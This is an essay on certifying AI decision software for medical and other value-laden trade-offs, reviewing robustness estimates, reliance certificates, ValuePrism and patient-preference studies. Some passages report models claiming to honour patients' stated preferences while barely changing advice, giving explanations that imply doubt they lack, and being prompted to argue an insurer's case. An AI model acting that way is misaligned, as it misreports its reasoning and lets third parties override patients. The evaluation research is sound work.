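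Levy and Perl insist on this order because the tolerated rate "cannot be inferred from system behaviour". They compare it to a speed limit. Accident records can show how many people die at each speed, but society still has to decide how many deaths it will accept in return for faster travel. They call for public deliberation to set the rate, with the reasons recorded so that affected people can contest them. They don't specify how the deliberation should work.

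This seems right to me, and it applies to the hip software's 95% limit as much as to a braking system. The second stage, which relies on two tools called RoMA and gRoMA, is less convincing. To test whether a car's camera system can recognise pedestrians, RoMA starts with an image the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or noise. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. On networks small enough to check exactly, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the true figures.

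The paper's case study, an automatic emergency brake, contains no measured results. It uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation, but the tests estimate the probability of failure per altered image, and a car processes many images an hour. Under the formula for the margin, the developer would also have to sample about 2.3 billion billion images to reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence.

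When the researchers added random typing errors to text given to language models, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in the cases they could verify. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the certificate no longer applies if real conditions move outside the certified range.

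For trade-offs, the main obstacle is that RoMA needs a correct answer to start from, because it counts changes away from that answer as failures. The public could agree to tolerate one failure in 1,000 and still disagree about whether giving growth hormone to the fourteen-year-old counts as a failure.

### Testing without correct answers

A certifier could ask a panel of doctors to grade the answers, but the doctors may disagree on the cases that matter. Zhao warns that even when they agree, their agreement alone cannot reveal a bias they all share.

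Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they had to test programs whose correct output nobody knew. In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester changes the input in a known way and asks how the output should change, if at all. For example, nobody may know the shortest route between two addresses in a large city, but opening a new road should never make it longer. If a route planner gives a longer route after the road opens, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

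The expected connection between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that keeps the sentiment should not change the verdict. Once someone has written a relation like this, a computer can generate as many tests from it as the budget allows. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

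Metamorphic testing can check parts of a trade-off. If a patient's risk of bleeding rises and everything else stays the same, advice about anticoagulants should never switch from stopping the drug to continuing it. Changing the patient's name should not affect the advice. A tester can check both relations without knowing the right threshold. But software would pass whether it treated one bleed as being as bad as a hundred clots or a hundred bleeds as no worse than one clot. The tests can show that the software responds to a consideration in the right direction, but not whether it gives that consideration the right weight.

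Someone also has to judge which changes to a case should not affect the advice. Even moving the patient to another town could matter if the new town has no hospital that can treat a bleed.

### The reliance certificate

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) define a recommendation's epistemic warrant as the range of reasonable variations in the situation across which it remains supported. Nobody can observe warrant directly, so they estimate it with a reliance certificate, a set of behavioural tests that vary the context and show over what range a model keeps the same recommendation. The version they tested covers choices between two options.

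Two kinds of variation matter. A refinement makes the context more specific, while an extension broadens it or shifts it to a related context. One of Vardi and Sedoc's examples is the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. Narrowing the group to engineering students is a refinement, and switching to high-school students is an extension.

The certificate has four tiers of tests, numbered T0 to T3. Suppose a model's first answer to the student question is "laptop". The tests might then run as follows:

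| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if this is the first tier where the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, but the model answers ten more times | The same question | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | "A tablet or a laptop?", or "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
| T2 | The context becomes narrower | Engineering students, art students | Conditional Warrant |
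| T3 | The context becomes broader or shifts | All students, high-school students | Basic Warrant |

If the model never changes its preference, the recommendation gets Strong Warrant. If the question is changed to "Which is worse?", the model should answer "tablet", since that expresses the same preference as before.

Suppose the model passes T0 and T1. At T2 it recommends a laptop for seven of the eight narrower groups but a tablet for art students, perhaps because they draw on the screen. The recommendation gets Conditional Warrant, and a buyer should find out what the student is studying. The results at T3 cannot raise the category. If the model had recommended a laptop for art students too but a tablet for high-school students, the recommendation would have got Basic Warrant. The buyer could then rely on it for any college student, but not for a high-school student.

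The definitions behind these categories concern what is actually supported, which may differ from what the model does. No Warrant means the recommendation is unsupported even in the original context. Conditional Warrant means it is supported there but unsupported in at least one reasonable refinement. Basic Warrant means it is supported in every reasonable refinement but unsupported in at least one reasonable extension. Strong Warrant means it is supported in every reasonable refinement and extension.

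A context-dependent trade-off should often get Conditional Warrant. For example, a model might be asked whether adults should stay on anticoagulants six months after a clot. Its answer ought to change for some narrower groups, such as people who have just had a serious bleed. If it recommended the drug for every group, it would get Strong Warrant, and that would be a reason for concern. A certifier would therefore learn more from which contexts changed the answer than from the warrant category, because clinicians could check whether those contexts should matter. Vardi and Sedoc suggest something similar for users, and propose extra tests around each reversal to locate the boundary more precisely.

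The reliance certificate covers one recommendation by one model and needs no approval from a competent body, so despite its name, it does not certify the system. Producing it takes about 30 extra queries, which software could run after the user asks a question.

### Does the certificate measure warrant?

Warrant can't be observed, so Vardi and Sedoc looked for patterns that should appear if the certificate measures it. They wrote 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics taken from records of real chatbot conversations, and tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the variations.

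Eighteen people first checked whether the variations were of the intended kind by comparing 24 of them with the original questions. The majority chose the intended relationship for 23. Individual judgements were less uniform. People recognised 98% of the narrower contexts as narrower, but agreed that the scope was unchanged for only 79% of the T1 variations. Some failures at T1 may therefore come from variations that altered the question.

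A second test used 40 questions on subjects such as hiring and hospitality, arranged in ten sets of four, with one question in each set for each category of warrant. Subject experts wrote five of the sets and reviewed the other five. For all six models tested, the certificate gave equal or higher categories, on average, to the questions that the experts had placed higher. With the categories scored from 0 to 3, the averages for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 0.3, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0, from the experts' lowest category to their highest. The trend was statistically significant for every model except the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano, which received No Warrant on 36 of the 40 questions.

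The results for single questions were less accurate. The certificate matched the experts' category 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random assignment. This matters because a user sees the certificate for one recommendation, not the average for ten.

The same test provides the best evidence that stability is related to good advice. For 30 of the questions, the experts had also named the better option. Whenever a model's recommendation on one of these received more than No Warrant, it was the option the experts preferred. This may not hold for disputed trade-offs, which often have no better option for experts to name.

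Vardi and Sedoc also compared the certificate with human consensus. They expected people to agree more about recommendations with more warrant, because people often imagine different versions of a question. Someone who knows an engineering student may picture that student, while a parent may think of a child in high school. If the same option is better in both cases, imagining different people won't make them disagree.

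Between 20 and 22 people answered each of the 100 questions. Higher warrant was associated with greater consensus for all seven models, and the link was significant for six. For those six, the rank correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, was 0.15. The highest correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in the rankings. The link remained when the researchers controlled for how long people took to answer, so differences in question difficulty probably don't fully explain it.

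Most of this predictive value came from the early tiers. Adding T1 to T0 significantly improved the prediction of consensus for six models, and adding T2 did so for four. T3 made no significant difference for any model, but few recommendations reached Basic Warrant, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for the tests of wording than for the tests of context, which matter more for trade-offs.

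The certificate adds information because a model's stated confidence can differ from the stability of its answer. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for a venue with 1,000. Two models reported 100% confidence, yet their answers changed under simple repetition and rewording. Another model was only 45% confident in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but it gave the same answer through every tier.

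### Stable answers can still be wrong

A model that always recommended treatment would pass every tier. Vardi and Sedoc call such models "stubborn" and advise organisations to try a model on varied questions before using it, to see whether it puts nearly all of them in the same category. This should expose a model that is stubborn about everything. It could miss one that gives sensible advice about laptops but always puts survival ahead of comfort, and repeating the question would produce the same mistake.

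Human consensus can't establish which answer is right either. In the study, participants split 14 to 8 over whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. Few experts would consider the two close, so the split probably reflects what the participants knew. People can also agree on something that later looks wrong, as many doctors once did about adjusting kidney function estimates for race. Vardi and Sedoc expect consensus to be related to warrant, but they don't treat it as a substitute. A correlation with consensus is therefore some evidence that the certificate measures what they intended, but it does not show that the recommendations are right.

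The number of tests is also small. A model that reverses its answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten repetitions at T0. At T2, if the eight refinements were a random sample and none caused a reversal, the 95% upper bound on the proportion of refinements that cause one would be 31%. But they were not a random sample, because a language model proposed them one after another in a single conversation. It might propose engineers and artists, but it is unlikely to propose a patient about to leave for Antarctica. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that gaps in coverage can only make warrant look greater than it is. They suggest using specialist knowledge to choose the contexts and letting the people who make the decision add their own.

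Whoever chooses the contexts also has to decide which are reasonable. Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined, noting that philosophers have built useful theories of knowledge around similar undefined terms. Their one constraint is that nobody may judge whether a variation is reasonable by whether the recommendation survives it. This is sensible for a theory, but in certification two assessors could follow the instructions faithfully and reach different categories for the same model and question. For example, a recommendation that college students buy a laptop has Conditional Warrant at best if students who already own one are a reasonable refinement, but may have Strong Warrant if they are not. A certifying body could reduce such disagreement by publishing a list of contexts for each use, but it would have to defend the list.

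A better test of the certificate would compare its results with outcomes. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) does this for a different method, which chooses among eight teaching strategies for an AI tutor. The method uses several mathematical models of how students learn. It picks a strategy only if that strategy comes out best on average, keeps its lead when any one student model or subject area is left out, and passes several other checks. Otherwise it makes no choice. Kadir withheld one student model each time and used it to score the decisions, so the simulation had a ground truth.

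Across 1,280 simulated settings, RankCert had a lower average loss than a simple method that always chose the tutor with the best score under one student model. Part of this advantage depends on a value judgement, because Kadir set the loss for making no choice at 0.01. Kadir also compared RankCert with a simpler rule that chose only when one student model was confident enough. The two made choices about equally often, and RankCert's choices were no better. Nobody has yet compared the reliance certificate with outcomes in this way, so its extra tiers might also add less than they seem to.

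The simpler tiers could still be useful before approval. A tester can see whether a model changes its recommendation when the order of the options is swapped, even if nobody knows which answer is right. A certifier could count these reversals as failures and apply the rule of three. If 2,995 independent cases drawn from a hospital's own case mix produced no reversals, the certifier could be 95% confident that swapping the options would change the recommendation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of that hospital's cases.

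GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the seven models but received No Warrant on 25 of the 100 questions. That is not necessarily a poor result, because Vardi and Sedoc included questions on which they expected little warrant. They argue that a model may reasonably waver when two options are nearly equal. The certifier would then have to decide whether to count wavering as a failure or allow the software to defer, which means making no recommendation and passing the decision to a person.

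## How do language models weigh conflicting values in medicine?

A model that gives the same advice every time may still favor the wrong values for the patient, so a certifier also needs to know which values it favors. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving models many cases in which every option has a drawback, then inferring from the answers how much weight the models give each consideration.

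### High against low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to lower their blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes and kidneys over years, while too much makes it fall low, which can cause confusion or a blackout within minutes. A sensor on the skin can record how much of the time a person's blood sugar is high, low or in between.

In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models compare glucose figures for pairs of invented patients, and turned the answers into a ranking. They then compared the ranking with the Glycemia Risk Index, a score that reflects experts' views of which readings matter most. Newer models agreed with the index more closely than older ones.

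*Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness* gives the formula, in which each term is a percentage of the time:

GRI = 3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high)

Each percentage point of time with mildly low blood sugar adds 2.4 to the index score, and each point with mildly high blood sugar adds 0.8, so the index treats one hour of mild lows as being as bad as three hours of mild highs. When the researchers made small changes to the invented patients, they found cases in which models weighed the two differently from the index.

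Suppose a model gives mild lows a weight of 1.2, half the index's weight. Ann spends 4% of her time mildly low and 20% mildly high, and Ben spends 1% mildly low and 28% mildly high. The index scores Ann at 25.6 and Ben at 24.8, so Ann is slightly worse off. The model's weights give 20.8 and 23.6, so it ranks Ben as worse off and might prioritize his highs over her lows. A third patient, who spends 40% of the time mildly high and 20% very high, scores 64 either way. If most test patients are like the third, the model will agree with the index nearly all the time, and a certifier who looks only at the average will miss the difference. Testing pairs like Ann and Ben, who have similar index scores but different mixes of highs and lows, would reveal it.

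*The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* explains that researchers fitted the index to 330 clinicians' rankings of two-week recordings from 225 adults, rather than to what later happened to patients. The index therefore isn't ground truth either, and a model that departs from it may be making a mistake or may be weighing lows as some sensible clinicians would. Someone who lives alone and no longer feels the warning signs of low sugar might want a ratio well above three to one.

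### How ValuePrism infers priorities

Most medical dilemmas have no index to settle them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePrism, a test of 50 cases in which doctors consider both options reasonable. One case concerns a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are out of proportion to what they can achieve. The doctor must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and keep the baby comfortable.

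A language model drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the decision depended more on medical evidence than on values, or because the dilemma was contrived. A second physician, who had not seen the first physician's assessment, had to approve each remaining case.

The method uses the four principles of medical ethics that also organise PRAISE: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Tags record whether each option promotes, violates or is neutral towards each principle. Suppose a man with heart failure wants to leave hospital today for his daughter's wedding. His doctors can discharge him with tablets or keep him in for drip treatment. Discharging him promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and keeping him in does the reverse.

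The researchers score "promotes" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1, then subtract the second option's scores from the first's. For discharge against staying, the difference is 1 − (−1) = +2 on autonomy and −2 on beneficence. Next they find the four weights that best fit a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases, using the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = wA × dA + wB × dB + wN × dN + wJ × dJ

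Here p is the proportion of answers that favour the first option, each d is a difference in scores, and each w is the weight on a principle. The models answered every case ten times, so p could be 0.9 for one case and 0 for another. A decision-maker who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when the other principles favour the alternative, will have a large wA.

The last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Each share is proportional to e^(w/T), where w is the weight and T controls how much the conversion stretches the differences between weights. The researchers simulated 500 decision-makers with known priorities and set T to 0.262, the value that recovered those priorities best.

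| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

These shares can exaggerate differences in the answers. GPT-5.2's share for autonomy is about a seventh of the physicians', but the difference in predicted answers for the man with heart failure is real but much smaller. When the shares are put back through the equation for his case, the physicians' weights predict that 56% of answers will favour discharge, and GPT-5.2's weights predict 22%.

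In 80% of the cases, GPT-5.2 gave the same recommendation at least nine times in ten. If the four weights explained its answers well, the same calculation would therefore give a figure close to 0% or 100% in a conflict as stark as this one, not 22%. Many of the answers must depend on other details of the case. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure how priorities vary with clinical context, which is what a certifier of context-dependent trade-offs most needs to know.

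### Are the models' priorities like doctors' priorities?

The 25 physicians all practised in the United States, and the researchers recruited most of them through academic medical centres. They often disagreed, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. The share each physician gave to autonomy ranged from 17% to 81%.

To see whether a model was unusual, the researchers measured how far its four shares were from the pooled physicians' shares, and did the same for each physician. Eight of the twelve models fell within the distance that covered 95% of the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were further away, and each gave autonomy a share of 13% or less.

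All twelve models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 individual physicians. Because each case states what the patient or family wants, this suggests that the models are more likely than doctors to recommend something else. Chandak and colleagues conclude that most of the models fall within the range of variation among physicians. This is true of the models' distance from the pooled figures, but that measure doesn't show the direction of the difference. The physician with an 81% share for autonomy is about as far from the pooled figures as GLM 4.6, whose share is 11%.

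The shares also depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time, mostly because they disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all. With the new tags, only six of the twelve models kept the same top priority. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. A certifier could therefore say with some confidence that GPT-5.2 is further from this panel than Gemini 3 Pro, but should be wary of certifying that a model "puts beneficence first".

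### Firm answers to divisive questions

GPT-5.2's consistency was typical. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in ten on 82% of the cases. Models were no less consistent where physicians were split, as the correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005. A doctor who asks the same question three times and gets the same answer therefore can't infer from this whether colleagues would agree.

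The original prompt told the models to choose, so the researchers retested ten of them without that instruction. About 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options, so none of these models can be relied on to defer just because a case is contentious.

The models were not simply ignoring the content. Rewording a sentence that expressed a value changed fewer than 9% of the answers, against 3% when nothing changed, while reversing its meaning changed 23%. The written responses also mentioned, on average, 86% of the principles on both sides of a case. A reader could come away thinking that the model had found the decision close, when it would have made the same recommendation ten times out of ten. (Whether such explanations reflect how the model reached its answer is a separate matter.)

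Each physician answered each case only once, so the study can't show that models are more consistent than individual physicians. It compares the variation in one model's repeated answers with the variation among 25 physicians. That is still the relevant comparison for a hospital deciding whether to let one model advise all the patients those 25 physicians would have seen.

The findings apply to particular versions of the models. The researchers ran the main tests in January 2026 and repeated the cases on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. Its share for autonomy had roughly doubled to 12%, which brought the model just inside the distance that covers 95% of physicians. A certifier who used that distance as a cut-off would have failed GPT-5.2 and passed GPT-5.6 Sol.

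### When the patient states a preference

A model's default would matter less if the model adjusted its advice to the patient's stated preferences. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with two cases based on real notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added to each case either one of twelve statements, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Four models each made a recommendation and scored its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

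With no stated preference, GPT-5.2's scores averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1's 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Pro's 2.0. The models always reported acknowledging a stated preference, but their scores moved by an average of only 0.5 points (Gemini) to 1.1 points (DeepSeek). Basu looked at eight statements that should make treatment more or less aggressive. DeepSeek's scores moved in the expected direction for all eight, Claude's and GPT-5.2's for six each, and Gemini's for five.

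The paper mistakenly describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum. The maximum is 4 points, so shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of it, as the paper's index shows. The lower figures result from dividing by four twice.

Even the correct figures probably make the models look less responsive than they are. Four of the twelve statements, such as wanting a simple plan, were not expected to affect aggressiveness but still count in the average. Also, a model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point. Nobody has established how large the shift should be. If chest discomfort might be a heart attack, a preference for natural remedies should change the advice very little.

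Basu then tried six remedies on GPT-5.2, using only the chest discomfort case.

| Remedy | Average shift, in points | Statements with the expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.58 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment in a decision matrix | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| Report its own default leanings first | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what it would advise a patient with opposite values | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
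| Follow worked examples | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt audit the advice | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |

The best two remedies gained a quarter of a point and one extra statement out of eight, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The decision matrix also added more than five seconds to each response. The audit could not have helped, because Basu recorded the auditor's comments without passing them back to the model. The most useful warning is that listing values, probably the first remedy a developer would try, produced slightly smaller shifts than doing nothing.

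Worked examples can also reduce a model's agreement with the person who provided them. In an older experiment reported by Harvard Medical School, Isaac Kohane gave models samples of his decisions about which patients to see first. GPT-4 then agreed with him more often, but Claude agreed with him less often and became less consistent with its earlier answers.

Basu's study is a pilot, since it used two cases, ran each once and relied on scores that the models gave themselves. Its most secure finding is that a certifier shouldn't accept a model's statement that it considered the patient's values as evidence that they affected the advice.

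### Value labels

Basu's measurements were meant to supply data for the proposed "Values In the Model" labels. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane led the *NEJM AI* paper that first proposed the labels, *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*. The paper came from a project called Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare.

The labels would work somewhat like nutrition labels on food. As Basu explains, they would separate values about resources and business models from values about the care of an individual. For instance, a hospital that earns money from each scan might use a system that recommends an MRI for a man's back pain, while his insurer's system recommends physiotherapy and waiting. Both recommendations can be medically defensible, so the man cannot tell from the advice alone that money influenced it. The developer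 would disclose any financial purpose on the label, and tests on a library of cases would supply the rest of the information.

The case library is harder to get right. Basu suggests that each area of medicine needs its own label, because GPT-5.2's default was 4 in cardiology and 3 in oncology. But those figures come from one case each, and two cardiology cases might differ just as much. The glucose study's lesson also applies to labels, since one that reports an average can be accurate and still not warn Ann's doctor. The library would also need regular replacement, because developers could train their models on published cases. Basu reports that the proposal found no existing organisation with the mix of expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to run the scheme.

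### What should a certificate require?

A certifier would struggle to say which priorities to require of every model, because the four principles of medical ethics are deliberately unranked. Copying the average doctor would not settle the choice, since the average depends on who is on the panel and how the researchers calculate it. When Chandak and colleagues analysed the same 25 physicians with a different statistical model, the share for autonomy rose from 44% to 56%.

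A minimum standard is easier to defend than a full set of priorities. Susan Wolf, a law professor who co-authored the label proposal, argues in the University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights* that evaluators should check AI systems against patients' established rights. For example, a certifier could fail a model that recommends treating a competent adult who has refused treatment, without deciding how much autonomy should count in other cases.

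Requiring disclosure would mean less work for the certifier and would help a hospital choose between products. It would help patients much less, because they rarely choose which model their hospital uses.

Responsiveness would help patients more. The tester would state opposite preferences in otherwise identical cases and check that the advice changes where it should, much as one can enter different threshold probabilities into simpler software. Somebody would first have to decide which preferences ought to change which advice, as Basu did for eight statements. It is also unclear how responsive developers can make these models. Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that current models are hard to steer towards different values. Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, report that simulating a range of perspectives made seven models better at reflecting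 diverse values, though they say earlier methods often fall short in health.

The flexibility that would let a model adapt its advice to a patient's values also lets other parties change that advice. For example, one prompt led GPT-4 to argue against growth hormone on an insurer's behalf. A certificate for responsiveness would therefore need to state whose preferences may change the advice, and the tester would have to check that instructions from the hospital or insurer don't quietly override the patient's preferences.

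The strongest combination of these requirements seems to be a minimum based on rights, evidence that the system responds to each patient within that minimum, and a disclosed default for patients who would rather not state a preference. Only the minimum requires the certifier to impose a view about values on everyone.

### One model or many doctors?

Chandak and colleagues worry that a single certified model would replace the variety of views among doctors. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case and the model always sides with the majority, the minority view disappears from the advice. Patients can now change doctors or get a second opinion, but asking the same model again will rarely produce a different answer.

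The variety among doctors is of limited use to patients, because patients don't usually get a doctor who shares their values. Chandak and colleagues cite research which found that doctors' beliefs about treatment explain regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences do, so a patient's treatment depends partly on where they live.

Suppose 60 of 100 patients would want surgery after a full discussion, and 40 would want to wait. Their doctors are split in the same proportions, each doctor recommends the option he or she favours, and patients see doctors at random. Then 52 patients would hear the recommendation that suits them: 36 who want surgery and 16 who want to wait. A model that recommends surgery to everyone would suit 60, and its default would also be easier to examine and change.

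However, the 40 who want to wait would never hear the model recommend it. With two doctors chosen at random, about 26 of the 40 would hear it from at least one. The uniform model does better on average by always failing the same people, who may share a trait such as age or religion. A model that asked about preferences and identified them correctly for 80% of each group would suit 80 patients, and no group would always get the wrong recommendation. The case for consistency is therefore strongest when it means using the same method for every patient, including asking the same questions about what they want.

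Making the model's recommendations vary as much as the doctors' would be a poor substitute. If a model recommended surgery at random 60% of the time, the advice a patient received would still depend on chance, as it does with the doctors, and the model's reliance certificate would rightly show No Warrant.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that several models with different priorities could advise together, although they note that choosing the models and weighting their votes would itself involve values. The benefit may be smaller than the differences in priorities suggest. The twelve models' measured priorities were about as diverse as the physicians', but pairs of models agreed on recommendations in 60% to 92% of the cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians. Part of this gap may be noise, since each model's recommendation was the majority of ten answers and each physician gave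 only one. Still, patients receive only the recommendations, so a hospital that wants a second opinion from another model should first check how often the two models disagree on cases like its own.

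## Are machine decisions easier to review than human ones?

A second opinion helps before a decision, but a patient may also want the decision reviewed afterwards. Suppose an 84-year-old woman learns that her hip replacement will happen 17 weeks later than it would have under the old queue. She complains, and the hospital appoints a reviewer. The reviewer's job depends on whether a surgeon ordered the list by judgement or followed the ranking software.

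Reviewability is the degree to which other people can examine, test and challenge a decision, and the process behind it, after it is made. Nobody can foresee every case, so certifiers can more easily approve a system if people can find and correct its mistakes later.

### Four things a reviewer may want

The simplest aid to review is a record of what the decider knew. A surgeon's notes contain what the surgeon thought worth writing down, and may leave out that the patient seemed frail or that the clinic was running late. Software can keep an exact copy of everything it received, if someone has set it up to do so. But that copy will lack anything nobody entered, such as the fact that the patient cares for a disabled husband.

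A reviewer may want to rerun a decision with one fact changed. With software, he can change a patient's age from 84 to 74, leave everything else the same, and see whether the patient moves up the priority list. He can't do this with a surgeon, who remembers the case and can guess why the reviewer is asking.

Researchers can approximate a rerun of a doctor's judgement by giving the doctor many written cases and fitting an equation to the ratings. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* did this with general practitioners in Ireland, using cases of chronic low back pain. On average, the equations accounted for 78% of the variation in a doctor's ratings of present severity and 71% for the risk of future disability, so the doctors were less consistent when judging future risk. They also gave a patient's motivation more weight in those judgements. This method describes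 a doctor's habits fairly well, but it can't show what happened in a particular consultation.

A third possibility is that the reviewer wants the true cause of the output. For the hip software, the cause is two scores and an equal weighting, which anyone can read. But an engineer can read every number in a large neural network and still not know why it produced a particular answer. Some developers therefore add a second program to explain the network. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a popular one called LIME, which varies the inputs, records the outputs and fits a simple model to the pattern. It might report "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The network didn't use that simple model to reach its answer, so the explanation is an inference about the network and can be wrong.

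Finally, the reviewer may want a reason that the patient can argue with, which is separate from what caused the decision. A surgeon might rank a patient lower because he dislikes her son, even though a good reason for the same ranking exists. Software might rank her correctly by using a measurement that only happens to correlate with benefit. For a trade-off, the reason matters most, because tracing the calculation can't settle whether need and benefit should count equally.

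| What the reviewer wants | Surgeon | Hip-scoring software | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of inputs | Whatever is in the notes | Exact, if logged | Exact, if logged with the full prompt |
| Rerun with one fact changed | Only roughly, over many cases | Easy | Possible with the same version, but answers may vary |
| True cause | Partly, from the surgeon's own account | The formula | Mostly unknown |
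| Reason to argue with | Yes, and the surgeon can answer back | Only from the people who chose the weights | Fluent, but may not match the cause |

Software clearly does better on the first two rows. The comparison on the last two depends on how well people's and models' explanations reflect what drove their decisions.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of how they make most of their choices, and that their explanations are mostly inferences made afterwards. Later experiments on "choice blindness", which Peters describes, seem to support this. Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the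 face they had rejected.

More recent evidence is more favourable to human introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices.

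The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Excluding participants who had an easy task because they used only one attribute lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their weights from their choices. A sample of decision scientists had predicted that people would do worse than they did.

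Both lines of research can be right, because people find it hard to explain why one face is more attractive than another, whereas the homes came with a list of attributes. A surgeon's task of balancing need against benefit is closer to choosing a home. But the participants had no motive to misreport, while a surgeon who is asked whether age affected a decision has a motive to give the safer answer.

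An accurate report also covers only one decision-maker. The physicians in the ValuePrism study often disagreed, so a patient's place on a list ranked by hand may depend on who ranked it. Reviewing one surgeon's decision does little to change how other surgeons decide. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes this point about government benefits, where thousands of officials decide similar claims. Overturning one official's decision may not even change how that official decides the next claim, while correcting an algorithm changes every later case it handles, even if the correction is mistaken.

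### The feeling of understanding

People may think they understand human decisions better than they do. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked about 400 people in each of three experiments to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm made a decision. Half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

| Decision | Human, rating only | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, rating only | Algorithm, after explaining |
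|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge assesses the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assesses video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reads a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered confidence in every case, and the drop was at least about twice as large for the human as for the algorithm. The researchers think that people imagine how they would decide and assume that the judge or radiologist does the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending and told others the opposite. This changed the size of the illusion for the judge but not for the algorithm. Asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist also shrank the illusion.

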